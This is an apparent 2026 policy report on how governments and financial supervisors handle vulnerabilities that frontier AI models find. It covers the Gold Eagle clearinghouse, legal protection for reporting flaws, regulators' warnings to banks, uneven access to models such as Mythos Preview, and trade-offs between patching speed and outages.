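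Much of the criticism concerns the tasks the order put first. Gold Eagle can stop participants from scanning the same code twice, but researchers elsewhere will still scan whatever they like. Moussouris thinks the government could more realistically coordinate its own agencies' scanning. Lorenc considers the emphasis on validation a bit outdated, since companies have become much better at telling real flaws from a model's mistakes. Anthropic's figures partly support him, as reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of the serious flaws they checked. But those reports came from an exceptionally capable model and a careful process, and maintainers also get reports from people who have neither.

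Capacity is a more serious problem. Moussouris said that the CERT Coordination Center does not have enough funding for the analysts such a program needs, so reports could wait in VINCE for weeks or months. If she is right, better intake software would mostly mean that reports wait for an analyst instead of waiting to be submitted. The institute plans to have AI rank the reports before they reach its analysts, which should help with sorting, but the analysts would still have to find the right person at a manufacturer and get an answer.

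Critics also question putting the Treasury in charge. The Treasury has a reason to be involved, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos Preview, but researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA. Moussouris said the Treasury has no such relationships and that coordinating disclosures is not its job.

The Software Engineering Institute's legal status may reassure some vendors and worry others. K&L Gates points out that it is a federally funded research center, and that such centers must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. A manufacturer can therefore show it a flaw with less fear that a rival will profit. But these centers must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which in this case is the Pentagon. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a vendor would want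 a written answer on whether its unpatched flaws could reach the NSA staff who break into foreign systems.

Moussouris also warned that VINCE would attract thieves, as any central store of unpatched flaws does. The clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by deleting a flaw's technical details once most users have patched it, and by leaving any details it doesn't need with the vendor.

Even the sceptics see some uses for Gold Eagle. Moussouris said it could be of real value if it validated reports before they reached maintainers, removed duplicates and sent each fix to everyone affected. The government knows more than any vendor about which industries criminals and foreign spies are attacking, so it can tell a maintainer which of fifty flaws to fix first. It can also tell a utility how to protect a machine that nobody can patch. Lorenc called this kind of advice "a really important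 role for the government". Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that small towns and local utilities would gain the most from shared information because they can't investigate flaws themselves.

Lorenc doubts that finders will ever think of Gold Eagle as the first place to report a flaw, but he expects them to use it when a problem needs national coordination. A flaw in a component inside forty brands of medical device needs that coordination because no single vendor can reach all the hospitals, whereas a flaw in one company's accounting software does not. A clearinghouse limited to such cases would need far fewer analysts than one that tried to take in everything AI models find.

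### What a bank risks by reporting

Gold Eagle depends on volunteers to report flaws, but their lawyers may advise them not to. A bank that reports a flaw in a system it uses creates a dated record that it knew about the danger. If criminals exploit the same flaw six months later, a regulator or a lawyer for the bank's customers will ask what the bank did in the meantime.

The think tank FDD (2026) warned a week after the launch that companies would hesitate to report flaws if doing so exposed them to lawsuits, antitrust problems or damage to their reputation. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that they would be especially reluctant to report a flaw that had no fix yet. He cited the case of SolarWinds, a software company through which Russian spies got into its customers' networks in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the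 company and its security chief in 2023, partly based on employees' messages to one another about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025, after the security chief had been a defendant for two years.

Reporting a newly discovered flaw in a database that thousands of companies use reveals little about a bank, but a report that the bank has left a payment server unpatched for a year is evidence against it. Gold Eagle mainly needs reports about shared software, and VINCE accepts some reports anonymously, so a careful bank can often report a flaw without describing its own systems. The legal objection is therefore strongest for information about how well particular operators protect themselves. The government would need that information to judge how exposed a whole industry is, but not to get a flaw fixed.

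### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection. A company that shares information about cyber threats under the law's conditions can't be sued for doing so, and the public can't obtain what it told the government through a freedom-of-information request. Competitors that exchange such information are protected from antitrust claims, and sharing it doesn't waive a company's attorney-client privilege. The law also limits what regulators may do with the information. CNA explains that the law protects companies that monitor their own networks for attacks, because such monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

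The law protects sharing information about a weakness but does not excuse the weakness itself. Customers who lose money in a break-in at a bank can still sue it over poor security, using evidence from other sources, such as its maintenance records.

Companies may not get even this protection. K&L Gates advises them not to assume that a report sent through a university-operated platform counts as sharing with the federal government, or that it qualifies for protection without going through the official channel. The separate Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program might serve an operator better, because it shields reports from disclosure and regulatory use once the government has validated them. The White House could settle the question by publishing terms for Gold Eagle that specify which protections apply, but it had not done so when K&L Gates wrote at the end of July.

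Independent researchers have weaker protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Any administration can change this policy, and it does not prevent state prosecutions or lawsuits by companies.

The 2015 law also keeps expiring. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it through a series of short extensions, with further brief lapses between them. When Gold Eagle began, the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The senior official on the launch press call said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". CNA reported on 12 November that the expiry date was now in December. Companies stay protected for what they shared while the law was in force, but a bank that finds a flaw this month can't be sure it will still be protected when it is ready to report in January.

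### Relief from enforcement

Members of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, met on 12 November and discussed how to get infrastructure operators to share details of flaws and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA. Officials asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News' account of a Bloomberg report.

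Accounts differ on who would benefit from the liability relief. Shorouk News describes it as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as protection for companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. The difference matters because when an AI model breaks into a hospital, the model's developer and the hospital are on opposite sides of the incident. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers that they must report incidents and fix the causes or face unspecified consequences.

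Companies have a fair argument for relief from penalties. Regulators usually ask whether a company took reasonable precautions, and what counts as reasonable has changed within months. Installing patches within 30 days was good practice in 2025, but in 2026 an attacker with a good model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours. Punishing a company under a standard that nobody had announced would be unfair, and it would encourage others to disclose as little as possible.

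Relief for companies hurts people who had no say in it, such as patients whose records are stolen, who suffer the same harm whether or not AI helped the thief. Almost any attack may now involve AI, so a company with poor security could blame a model for a break-in that used a password the company had never changed. A blanket exemption would also reward companies that never reported anything.

Fines after a break-in matter more when regulators carry out fewer inspections. In a 3 June letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), a senator complained to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the administration had sharply cut the number of bank examiners while AI was making attacks easier. A bank has little to fear from regulators for delaying an expensive upgrade if examiners visit less often and agencies also stop bringing cases.

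Aviation offers a better model. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for crimes or accidents. The regulator can still use evidence it gets in other ways. Pilots trust the system largely because NASA is not the regulator.

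A similar rule for software flaws could bar regulators from using a report against the company that filed it, if the company reported promptly and then installed a patch or took other precautions by an agreed date. A bank would lose the protection if it reported a flaw and then ignored it for a year, or if it reported only after a break-in. Barney wants something close to this, with protection for companies that report their own problems and penalties kept in reserve. The CERT Coordination Center could take NASA's role if its agreement with the Pentagon kept the reports from both regulators and intelligence agencies.

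The task force can't create such a rule by itself. Federal agencies may decide not to bring their own cases, but they can't stop customers from suing or state attorneys general from enforcing state law. That would take an act of Congress, and Congress has so far renewed the 2015 law only for short periods.

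## How financial authorities warn banks and help them get access

A clearinghouse like Gold Eagle needs companies to report flaws to the government. Governments also have to warn the companies at risk, and in April 2026 they started by warning banks.

Trouble at one bank quickly spreads to others. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told MPs in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) that financial firms depend on the same suppliers and software components, so one flaw could disrupt many of them at once. Banks also rely on payments from each other. Suppose a bank expects £500 million from another bank by noon and needs that money to pay out £450 million in the afternoon. If an attack stops the other bank from sending the money, the first bank must borrow or delay its own payments, even though it wasn't attacked itself.

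An outage can also make customers lose confidence in their bank. Those who can't log in don't know whether the bank has a computer problem or has run out of money, and some will withdraw their savings as soon as they can. Banks lend out much of their depositors' money for years at a time, so even a healthy bank can't repay everyone in a week.

Banks were also the easiest operators to reach. A finance minister can call together the heads of the largest banks at short notice, which would be impossible with the operators of thousands of waterworks, and supervisors already know the banks' systems.

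### The meeting of 7 April

On Tuesday 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks at the Treasury. The bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*.

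White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying the two officials "went through the cyber risks to make sure that they were aware of them".

Most other details come from unnamed sources. Those cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) said the people summoned included Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, could not attend. The sources said officials wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models. None of these accounts mentions a deadline, a specific instruction or a particular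 system to fix. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury did not respond.

Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back from the public "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic, however, had said it limited the release to let software makers fix flaws first. It is unclear how much the government influenced that decision.

Five weeks earlier, on 2 March, Bessent had announced that the Treasury itself was "terminating all use of Anthropic products" at President Trump's direction (Salcedo, *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says*, 2026). AFP's *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech* (2026) explains that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demand for unconditional military use of its models. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that the department's software developers had mostly used Claude Code, a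 programming tool. Bessent's announcement confirms the reports of a ban, but not when the last employee stopped using the products.

Officials were informed despite the ban. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had briefed senior officials and important companies before the announcement. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the meeting as a sign that it was about financial stability and unrelated to the administration's dispute with Anthropic. But the ban probably made it harder for the Treasury to test the model on its own systems and tell banks what it had learned.

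Other companies had to rely on the press. On 15 April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell published a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which cites news reports for its account of the meeting. The firm advised companies to keep a complete inventory of their devices and programs, patch faster, check their suppliers' security, and divide their networks so that a break-in can't spread. It said none of these measures was new. If officials gave the bankers similar advice, they could safely have given it to everyone.

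### How Britain warned its firms

British authorities worked mainly through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England co-chairs with the trade association UK Finance. By 13 April, Mythos was on the agenda for the group's next meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). The British Treasury, the NCSC and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, were due to attend. Computer Weekly's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic AI model* reported that these authorities were also talking to each other about possible flaws in important computer systems.

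The group met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). That was optimistic, since Britain's large banks had not yet been able to try the model. In July Bailey told MPs that the Bank was considering whether the standard it expected for recovering from an attack was still high enough.

On 15 May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement for all regulated firms and for the companies that run financial markets. The FCA's copy says boards should understand the risk and take account of systems that vendors no longer support when deciding what to spend. It also says firms should know which outside software they use, including open-source components, and be able to fix large numbers of flaws quickly. A closing note says the statement isn't meant to introduce new expectations.

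A large bank with its own security department would have learned little from the statement. It was probably more useful to a small lender with no seat at CMORG's meetings. CMORG also ran a webinar for regulated firms on 14 May and in June published guidance that the NCSC helped write. Bailey said the Bank had also contacted smaller firms, but he did not say how many or what help they received.

When MPs asked Bailey who was in charge, he replied that regulators, the government and the security authorities shared responsibility for protecting the financial system from cyberattacks, with the Treasury as the lead department. Sharing the work makes sense for writing guidance but is less suitable for negotiating with a developer or a foreign government over access to a model, where somebody has to be responsible for the result.

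### How British banks got access

On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said British financial institutions would get Mythos Preview "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). She explained in Computer Weekly's *Bank cyber teams on red alert as Anthropic promises them Mythos* that the company had wanted to learn from a small group first. The Financial Times' *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks* reported that the British government was also in talks with Anthropic about access for important organisations.

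Six weeks later, British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) quotes Bailey on 29 May as saying that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration".

OpenAI was the first to help, giving nine major British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in early June, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI opens cyber AI model to major UK banks*. NatWest and Santander already had access under existing agreements. This helped substantially, but the general GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, so banks without Mythos may still have had more trouble telling which flaws were dangerous.

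Figueiredo and Gerace (2026) reported on 3 June that Anthropic was also preparing to give more financial firms access to Mythos (*More financial services firms to get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). US export controls on the newer Mythos 5 began on 12 June. Foreign partners were still waiting for it when the controls ended.

By mid-July, only a very small number of banks in Britain had access to Mythos, and most of those were the British operations of US lenders, Harriet Rees told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Rees is the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI. A week earlier, the head of one of Britain's largest banks had said that the big lenders still had no date for getting access. Anthropic told Reuters that it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States.

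On the day that interview appeared, an MP asked Bank of England officials what access firms had to frontier models. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, answered that firms were testing "those types of capabilities" on their own systems and that defenders typically get them before attackers do. His answer is consistent with what Rees said, since many banks did have OpenAI's model, but he did not mention in it that most British banks lacked Mythos.

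British banks have been able to apply for Anthropic's Defense tier since October, but most of its members are unnamed, so it is hard to tell how many banks have done so.

Rees wants Britain to build its own AI models and form relationships with developers outside the United States, for example in France and China. Bailey has mostly asked for international cooperation. He also leads the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries. In a letter on 31 August, he told G20 finance ministers and central bankers that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). But so far, British banks seem to have got a strong model sooner through competition between developers than through diplomacy.

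### The euro area and Asia

Other authorities differed in how quickly they put their warnings in writing and which firms they wrote to.

| Authorities | First written warning to firms | Sent to | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Advisory of 17 April | All financial institutions | 10 |
| United Kingdom | Joint statement of 15 May | All regulated firms and market infrastructure | 38 |
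| Euro area | European Central Bank letter of 7 July | Chief executives of the largest banks | 91 |
| United States | No public guidance from the main bank regulators by 29 May | – | – |

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) told firms that other developers would probably produce similar models and that access might not stay restricted, according to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats* (2026). MAS met the chief executives of major financial institutions in May. *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) reports that the institutions' boards were to take responsibility for the risk rather than leave it to technical staff.

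In July, MAS and Singapore's bank association, ABS, announced a joint taskforce whose members had been working together since May (MAS and ABS, 2026). The taskforce will run trials of advanced AI security tools and write guidance, according to Charltons Quantum's *MAS and ABS Establish AI Risk Taskforce* (2026). Shared trials could be particularly useful to small banks, which could learn from the results without getting a model and hiring people to run it.

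Japan accepted OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5 Cyber for Japanese financial institutions after its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, held talks with an OpenAI executive in Tokyo, Cyber Daily reported. Katayama did not name the institutions, but said that they and the government also expected to get Mythos.

Euro area banks waited longer for access to Mythos. In April the president of Germany's central bank, Joachim Nagel, called for all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that the banks might get it within days or weeks. But euro area banks still had no access in July, according to a Reuters report cited by PostQuantum.

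An official of the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest euro area banks, told them that lacking access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction", according to American Banker's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*. A bank can still replace old systems and install patches without Mythos, but it is less able to find unknown flaws in the programs it wrote itself.

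The ECB's letter came late, but it required banks to submit plans by 31 October, according to the Austrian regulator's summary, FMA's *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). Smaller euro area banks answer mainly to national supervisors, who were working with the EU's financial regulators on common expectations for all financial firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

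### Small banks and market operators

Access was uneven even among American banks. Besides JPMorganChase, Bank of America had been in Glasswing from the start, though Anthropic had not named it, according to a source cited in Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 16 April BNY, another large US bank, was testing new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. British lenders asked American banks that had the model for advice, the Financial Times found, but a community bank without such contacts could not do the same.

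How much a bank loses by waiting depends on whose software it runs. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in Windows, every bank that installs the patch benefits. But a large bank has to find flaws in its own payment program itself. Most community banks write little software. They typically rent their core system, the program that records accounts and balances, from a company that serves many other banks. Giving that company a strong model would protect more people than giving one to each of those banks, few of which employ anyone who could use it.

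The same reasoning applies to market operators such as Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange and several clearing houses. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and completes a trade if one of them fails. An attack that shut one down could affect every firm that trades through it, so these operators have at least as good a claim to early access as a large bank. Yet in mid-April an executive at a large European financial infrastructure group said the company had not been able to test Mythos, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

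Bodies that share information within an industry can narrow some of these gaps. The best known in finance is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that financial firms set up in 1999. A member that detects an attack can send the technical details to the center, anonymously if it wishes, and the center alerts the other members. Senders label information under the Traffic Light Protocol to control who may see it. The labels range from red, for direct recipients only, to clear, for anyone. CMORG labelled its June guidance clear, so firms outside the group could use it too.

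The Glasswing terms, which Anthropic loosened in May, allow JPMorganChase to warn other banks about a flaw through FS-ISAC but don't require it to, and its lawyers may worry about the legal risks of reporting. An alert about an unpatched flaw could also leak if it goes to thousands of firms. FS-ISAC can reduce that danger by sending most members only the product's name and a way to protect it, such as turning off a feature until the patch is ready. The alert still helps a bank only if someone there has time to read it and act on it.

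### What a private warning owes everyone else

Officials have good reasons to meet bankers in private. Executives can describe their banks' weaknesses candidly, and a chief executive whom the Treasury secretary has personally warned is more likely to pay for repairs. Public alarm can also do damage. When the Daily Mail published a claim that the Bank of England's defenses were unsophisticated, Bailey called it "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous" in his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (2026).

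Secrecy was a poor way to avoid alarm in April, though. Anthropic announced the model's abilities on the day of the meeting, and Bloomberg reported the meeting two days later. The public learned that officials had urgently summoned the country's most powerful bankers, but not what the officials had advised. That was probably more frightening than ordinary security advice would have been. According to American Banker, the Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators had still not published guidance on the new models by 29 May, so small banks had waited more than seven weeks for advice that their regulators could have sent in April.

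When authorities warn the largest banks about a new AI model, they should send every firm they supervise a short notice the same day, explaining what the model can do, which systems to check first and whom to call for help. They should limit details of an unpatched flaw to those who can fix it or who run the affected product, whatever the size of the firm. Officials who negotiate access to a model should seek it for the companies that supply small banks as well as for the largest lenders.

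Unlike a meeting with a few executives, a warning to everyone may lead thousands of firms to rush to patch the same systems in the same week. Benjamin told MPs that software upgrades can cause outages. A good notice would therefore tell banks which repairs can't wait and which they should test first, so that patching doesn't shut down payments.

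## What supervisors ask of banks

A bank's managers can agree with a warning and still put off the work it calls for. Supervisors make that harder because they can inspect the bank's records and keep asking until the bank makes changes.

### From a question to an order

Suppose an examiner asks a bank how long it took to install its last 50 urgent patches. The records show an average of 40 days, although the bank's policy allows 10. The examiner writes this up as a finding and sets a deadline for fixing it. The bank submits a plan, and the examiner returns to check the work. If the bank misses the deadline, the supervisor can issue a formal order, impose a fine or restrict the bank's business. Few cases get that far, because managers know about these penalties.

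Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the largest euro area banks in July 2026. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, she asked each bank for a plan that lists its measures, the people responsible, the resources and the dates. The examiners assigned to each bank will discuss the plan with its managers and monitor progress. The ECB will also compare the plans and tell the banks what it learns.

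Buch told banks to fix without delay the weaknesses that examiners had already found, including those from a 2024 cyber resilience stress test. This may be the most useful instruction in the letter, since finding those weaknesses doesn't require a frontier model. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT questionnaire from September to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections and to less relevant repairs.

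The letter is not a formal order, but it relies on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has bound financial firms since January 2025. A&O Shearman treats the plans as compulsory and expects national regulators to demand similar ones from smaller banks (*ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). If a bank does not meet a request, the ECB can issue a binding decision with a daily penalty. In November 2025 it made the Spanish bank Abanca pay €187,650 for missing a deadline to assess its climate risks.

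American examiners call a written finding a Matter Requiring Attention. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) have adopted a joint rule on when examiners may issue one. The OCC wants examiners to concentrate on the most significant risks. Under the test the agencies proposed in October 2025, examiners could generally issue a finding only for a breach of banking law or a practice that could materially harm the bank's finances. An examiner would struggle to show that slow patching meets such a test before an attack.

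Supervisors also have to protect the information they collect. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the US Treasury's financial crime unit took some systems offline in late November after an intruder got in. The plans the ECB collects would show a thief which banks have old systems and when they expect to replace them. Examiners can judge most plans without a list of individual unpatched flaws, so banks should leave that list out.

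### Which measures are binding

Most of the measures that authorities have adopted since April are advice. The binding rules are mostly older.

| Measure | What it covers | Binding on banks? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Patching, testing, suppliers and recovery | Yes |
| ECB letter, July | A plan by 31 October | Not a formal order, but backed by DORA and the ECB's power to issue one |
| European Systemic Risk Board warning, published in July | Asks authorities to reflect AI risks in their supervision | No |
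| New York's letters, May | Risk assessments, patching times, suppliers and backups | No, but the state's cybersecurity regulation is |
| US federal regulators' questions, reported in October | AI agents, Chinese technology and cyber defence | Banks must answer examiners, but the regulators have not prescribed measures |
| OCC framework, November | How examiners assess a bank's own use of AI | No |
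| British operational resilience rules | Keeping disruption to important services within set limits | Yes |
| British joint statement, May, and later pressure for separate recovery systems | Patching, suppliers and recovery | No |
| Financial Stability Board and IMF warnings | Preparation by firms and governments | No |

On 21 May the New York Department of Financial Services sent two letters to the firms it regulates, which include banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies. It recommended that they review their patching timelines "to determine whether accelerated detection and remediation processes are necessary", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A bank may decide that they are not, but it will need to justify that decision in the risk assessment that state law already requires it to keep.

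Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) says NYDFS often takes enforcement action after issuing guidance. The law firm expects examiners to ask whether a bank has shortened its patching deadlines, identified the suppliers it can't do without, and tested whether it can restore its backups.

Britain has relied more on persuasion. The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed several firms and warned that frontier models may expose weaknesses in the firms' existing arrangements, according to Linklaters' *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*.

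The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, can't give orders to banks. It raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Its main contribution is to explain why simply telling banks to patch faster could go wrong.

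### Fast patches and outages

Banks test patches before installing them because a bad one can stop payments. If too many critical patches arrive at once, a bank must either stay exposed while it tests them or test less and risk an outage, according to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). Regulators are partly responsible for this dilemma, since their rules require careful testing and approval of changes.

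The ESRB's longer report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed Windows machines worldwide. One estimate put the cost to the 500 largest American companies at more than $5 billion. Andrew Bailey, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, similarly warns in Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* that more frequent patching could itself disrupt firms if their testing and recovery processes can't adapt.

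In a hypothetical case, twenty banks use the same component to check and sign outgoing payments. On Monday, its maker releases a patch for a flaw that lets an intruder alter payments. A capable AI model could turn the patch into an exploit by that evening, but each bank normally takes ten days to test and approve a change.

Suppose a bank that hasn't installed a patch faces a 2% chance each day of a successful attack, which would cost it £200 million. Installing the patch untested carries a 10% chance of an outage costing £20 million, and each day of testing halves that chance. The bank can also use compensating controls, which reduce the danger while the flaw remains. It could block most machines from connecting to the flawed component and require a second person to approve large payments. Suppose these controls cut the daily chance of a successful attack to 0.2%. A bank that has practised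 restoring the old version might also keep the cost of an outage down to £4 million.

The table gives the average loss, in millions of pounds, for different amounts of testing. The inputs are illustrative.

| Precautions | No testing | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 19.3 | 36.6 |
| Compensating controls | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Controls and a practised return to the old version | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

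The usual ten days of testing is the worst choice in every row. A bank with no precautions should install the patch immediately, despite the risk. If it has controls in place, it should test the patch for about two days first. If it can also undo a bad patch quickly, immediate installation is the best choice. Undoing a patch brings back the flaw, however, so the controls have to stay in place until a working patch is running.

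This calculation considers each bank in isolation. If all twenty banks install a faulty patch on Monday, they could all stop paying one another at the same time, which is much worse than twenty outages on different days. A supervisor can see this shared risk when no single bank can, and could ask two or three well-prepared banks to install the patch first while the others rely on their controls for a day.

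### Fixed deadlines or judgement

A fixed deadline is easy to check and leaves a bank little room for excuses. The card industry's security standard, for example, gives companies that handle card data a month to patch critical flaws. But fixed deadlines go out of date, and a month is now far too long. A three-day rule for every serious flaw, however, would make banks rush changes even to machines that attackers can hardly reach.

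Risk-based rules let a bank deal first with the flaws that endanger it most. If the payment component in the example were harder to reach and the daily chance of attack were only 0.1%, the best choice would be to test for three days, even without extra controls. The US government applies risk-based rules to its own civilian agencies. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a CISA directive, issued after the June executive order, that ranks flaws by demonstrated risk and how easily attackers can exploit them.

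The ESRB points out that ranking takes time too, because someone has to assess each flaw against each affected system. A large number of critical flaws could overload that process. A bank can also abuse its discretion by rating a flaw as low risk because the repair is inconvenient.

DORA combines both approaches. Its detailed rules require banks to scan the systems behind critical services at least weekly, set their own deadlines for patches, and have a procedure for deadlines they can't meet. Supervisors could go further by setting fixed deadlines for finding and containing a flaw, because those steps rarely risk an outage, while giving banks more flexibility on when to patch. For the payment component, they could require the following.

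| Deadline | What the bank must do | What the examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Find every copy of the component, including those its suppliers run | The inventory and suppliers' replies |
| 24 hours | Install the patch or put compensating controls in place | Network settings and logs |
| 3 days | Install the tested patch, or have a named executive approve a dated exception | Test results and the signed exception |
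| Twice a year | Practise undoing a patch and rebuilding the payment system from clean copies | The measured recovery times |

The four-hour deadline may be the hardest to meet, because many banks don't have a complete list of the components in their software. If a second person has to approve every large payment, some will be late, so the bank needs to decide in advance which ones can wait.

### Suppliers and AI developers

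A bank can't patch a component that its supplier runs. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, notes that financial firms depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software. Buch wrote that banks remain fully accountable for services they outsource and that their contracts should allow for emergency patches. A small bank has little power to demand such terms from the company that runs its accounts. American supervisors can help because a 1962 law lets them examine such companies directly.

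Under DORA, financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers and include certain terms in contracts with them. The ESRB warns that these registers may miss open-source components and suppliers further down the chain, and some firms don't have to keep one. The law also lets EU authorities designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, then inspect them and fine them if they refuse to cooperate. The authorities' recommendations to these suppliers are not binding, but supervisors can make banks stop using a supplier's service as a last resort.

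The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. When a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the oversight therefore covers Amazon's service but not how Anthropic trains or releases its models.

Britain's critical third-party regime works similarly. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set requirements for those suppliers, investigate them and restrict the services they provide to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

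Both regimes can apply to an AI developer, but only as a supplier. They cover a developer whose service fails and leaves banks without their security tools, but they don't help much if a criminal uses that developer's model to attack a bank. They have no effect on a developer such as Z.ai if no bank buys its services. The ESRB looks to the EU's AI Act to fill part of this gap, because the Act covers general-purpose models from any country once they are on the EU market or people in the EU use their output.

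New York's financial regulator, which supervises banks, also gets authority over large AI developers' risk programs under amendments to the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. From January 2027, it can ask banks what attacks they have seen and ask developers how they prevent their models from being used in such attacks. No other authority in this section has such direct powers over both banks and AI developers.

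### AI agents in a bank's defences

Banks are starting to defend themselves with AI agents, which can act as well as advise. British authorities encouraged this in May, when they urged firms to use automated tools that can respond as fast as AI-driven attacks unfold, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*.

American regulators have asked more about how banks control such agents. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report based mostly on unnamed sources, describes questions that the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC have put to banks of all sizes. The regulators ask what an agent may do, who approves its actions, whether the bank can trace its decisions afterwards and how staff can shut it down. They also ask whether banks use Chinese technology,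 so a bank that keeps a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback may have to justify that choice.

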